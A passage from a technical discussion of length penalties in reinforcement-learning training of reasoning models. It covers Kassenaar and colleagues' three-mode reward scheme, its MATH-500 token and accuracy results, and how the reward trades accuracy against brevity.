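Kassenaar and colleagues also object that a single discount puts the same pressure on every question, however much reasoning it needs. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Think Dense, Not Long* that fixed length penalties suppress necessary reasoning on hard problems and leave padding on easy ones. Their method compares lengths only among the correct answers in a group and adjusts the penalty to the share of the group that is correct.

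In principle, a single γ allows different lengths for different questions. If a short attempt at a hard question never succeeds and a 2,000-token attempt succeeds half the time, the long attempt is better at every γ above 0. The objection is stronger when applied to training, where habits learned on easy questions can carry over to hard ones.

Kassenaar and colleagues instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1.3 × 0.99984^L in the quickest mode, 1.2 × 0.99994^L in the short mode and 1 in the long mode. Answers that exceed 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the short mode count as wrong during training. On 500 MATH problems, the average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model chose the long mode more often for harder problems. Models trained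 in one fixed mode would need about 27% more tokens for the same accuracy, based on interpolation between their results. The comparison did not include a single discount without token limits, so it doesn't show how much the separate discounts contributed.

Accuracy no longer comes first under this reward. A correct 256-token answer in the quickest mode receives 1.25, so that mode has a higher expected reward than the long one whenever its chance of success is more than 80% of the long mode's.
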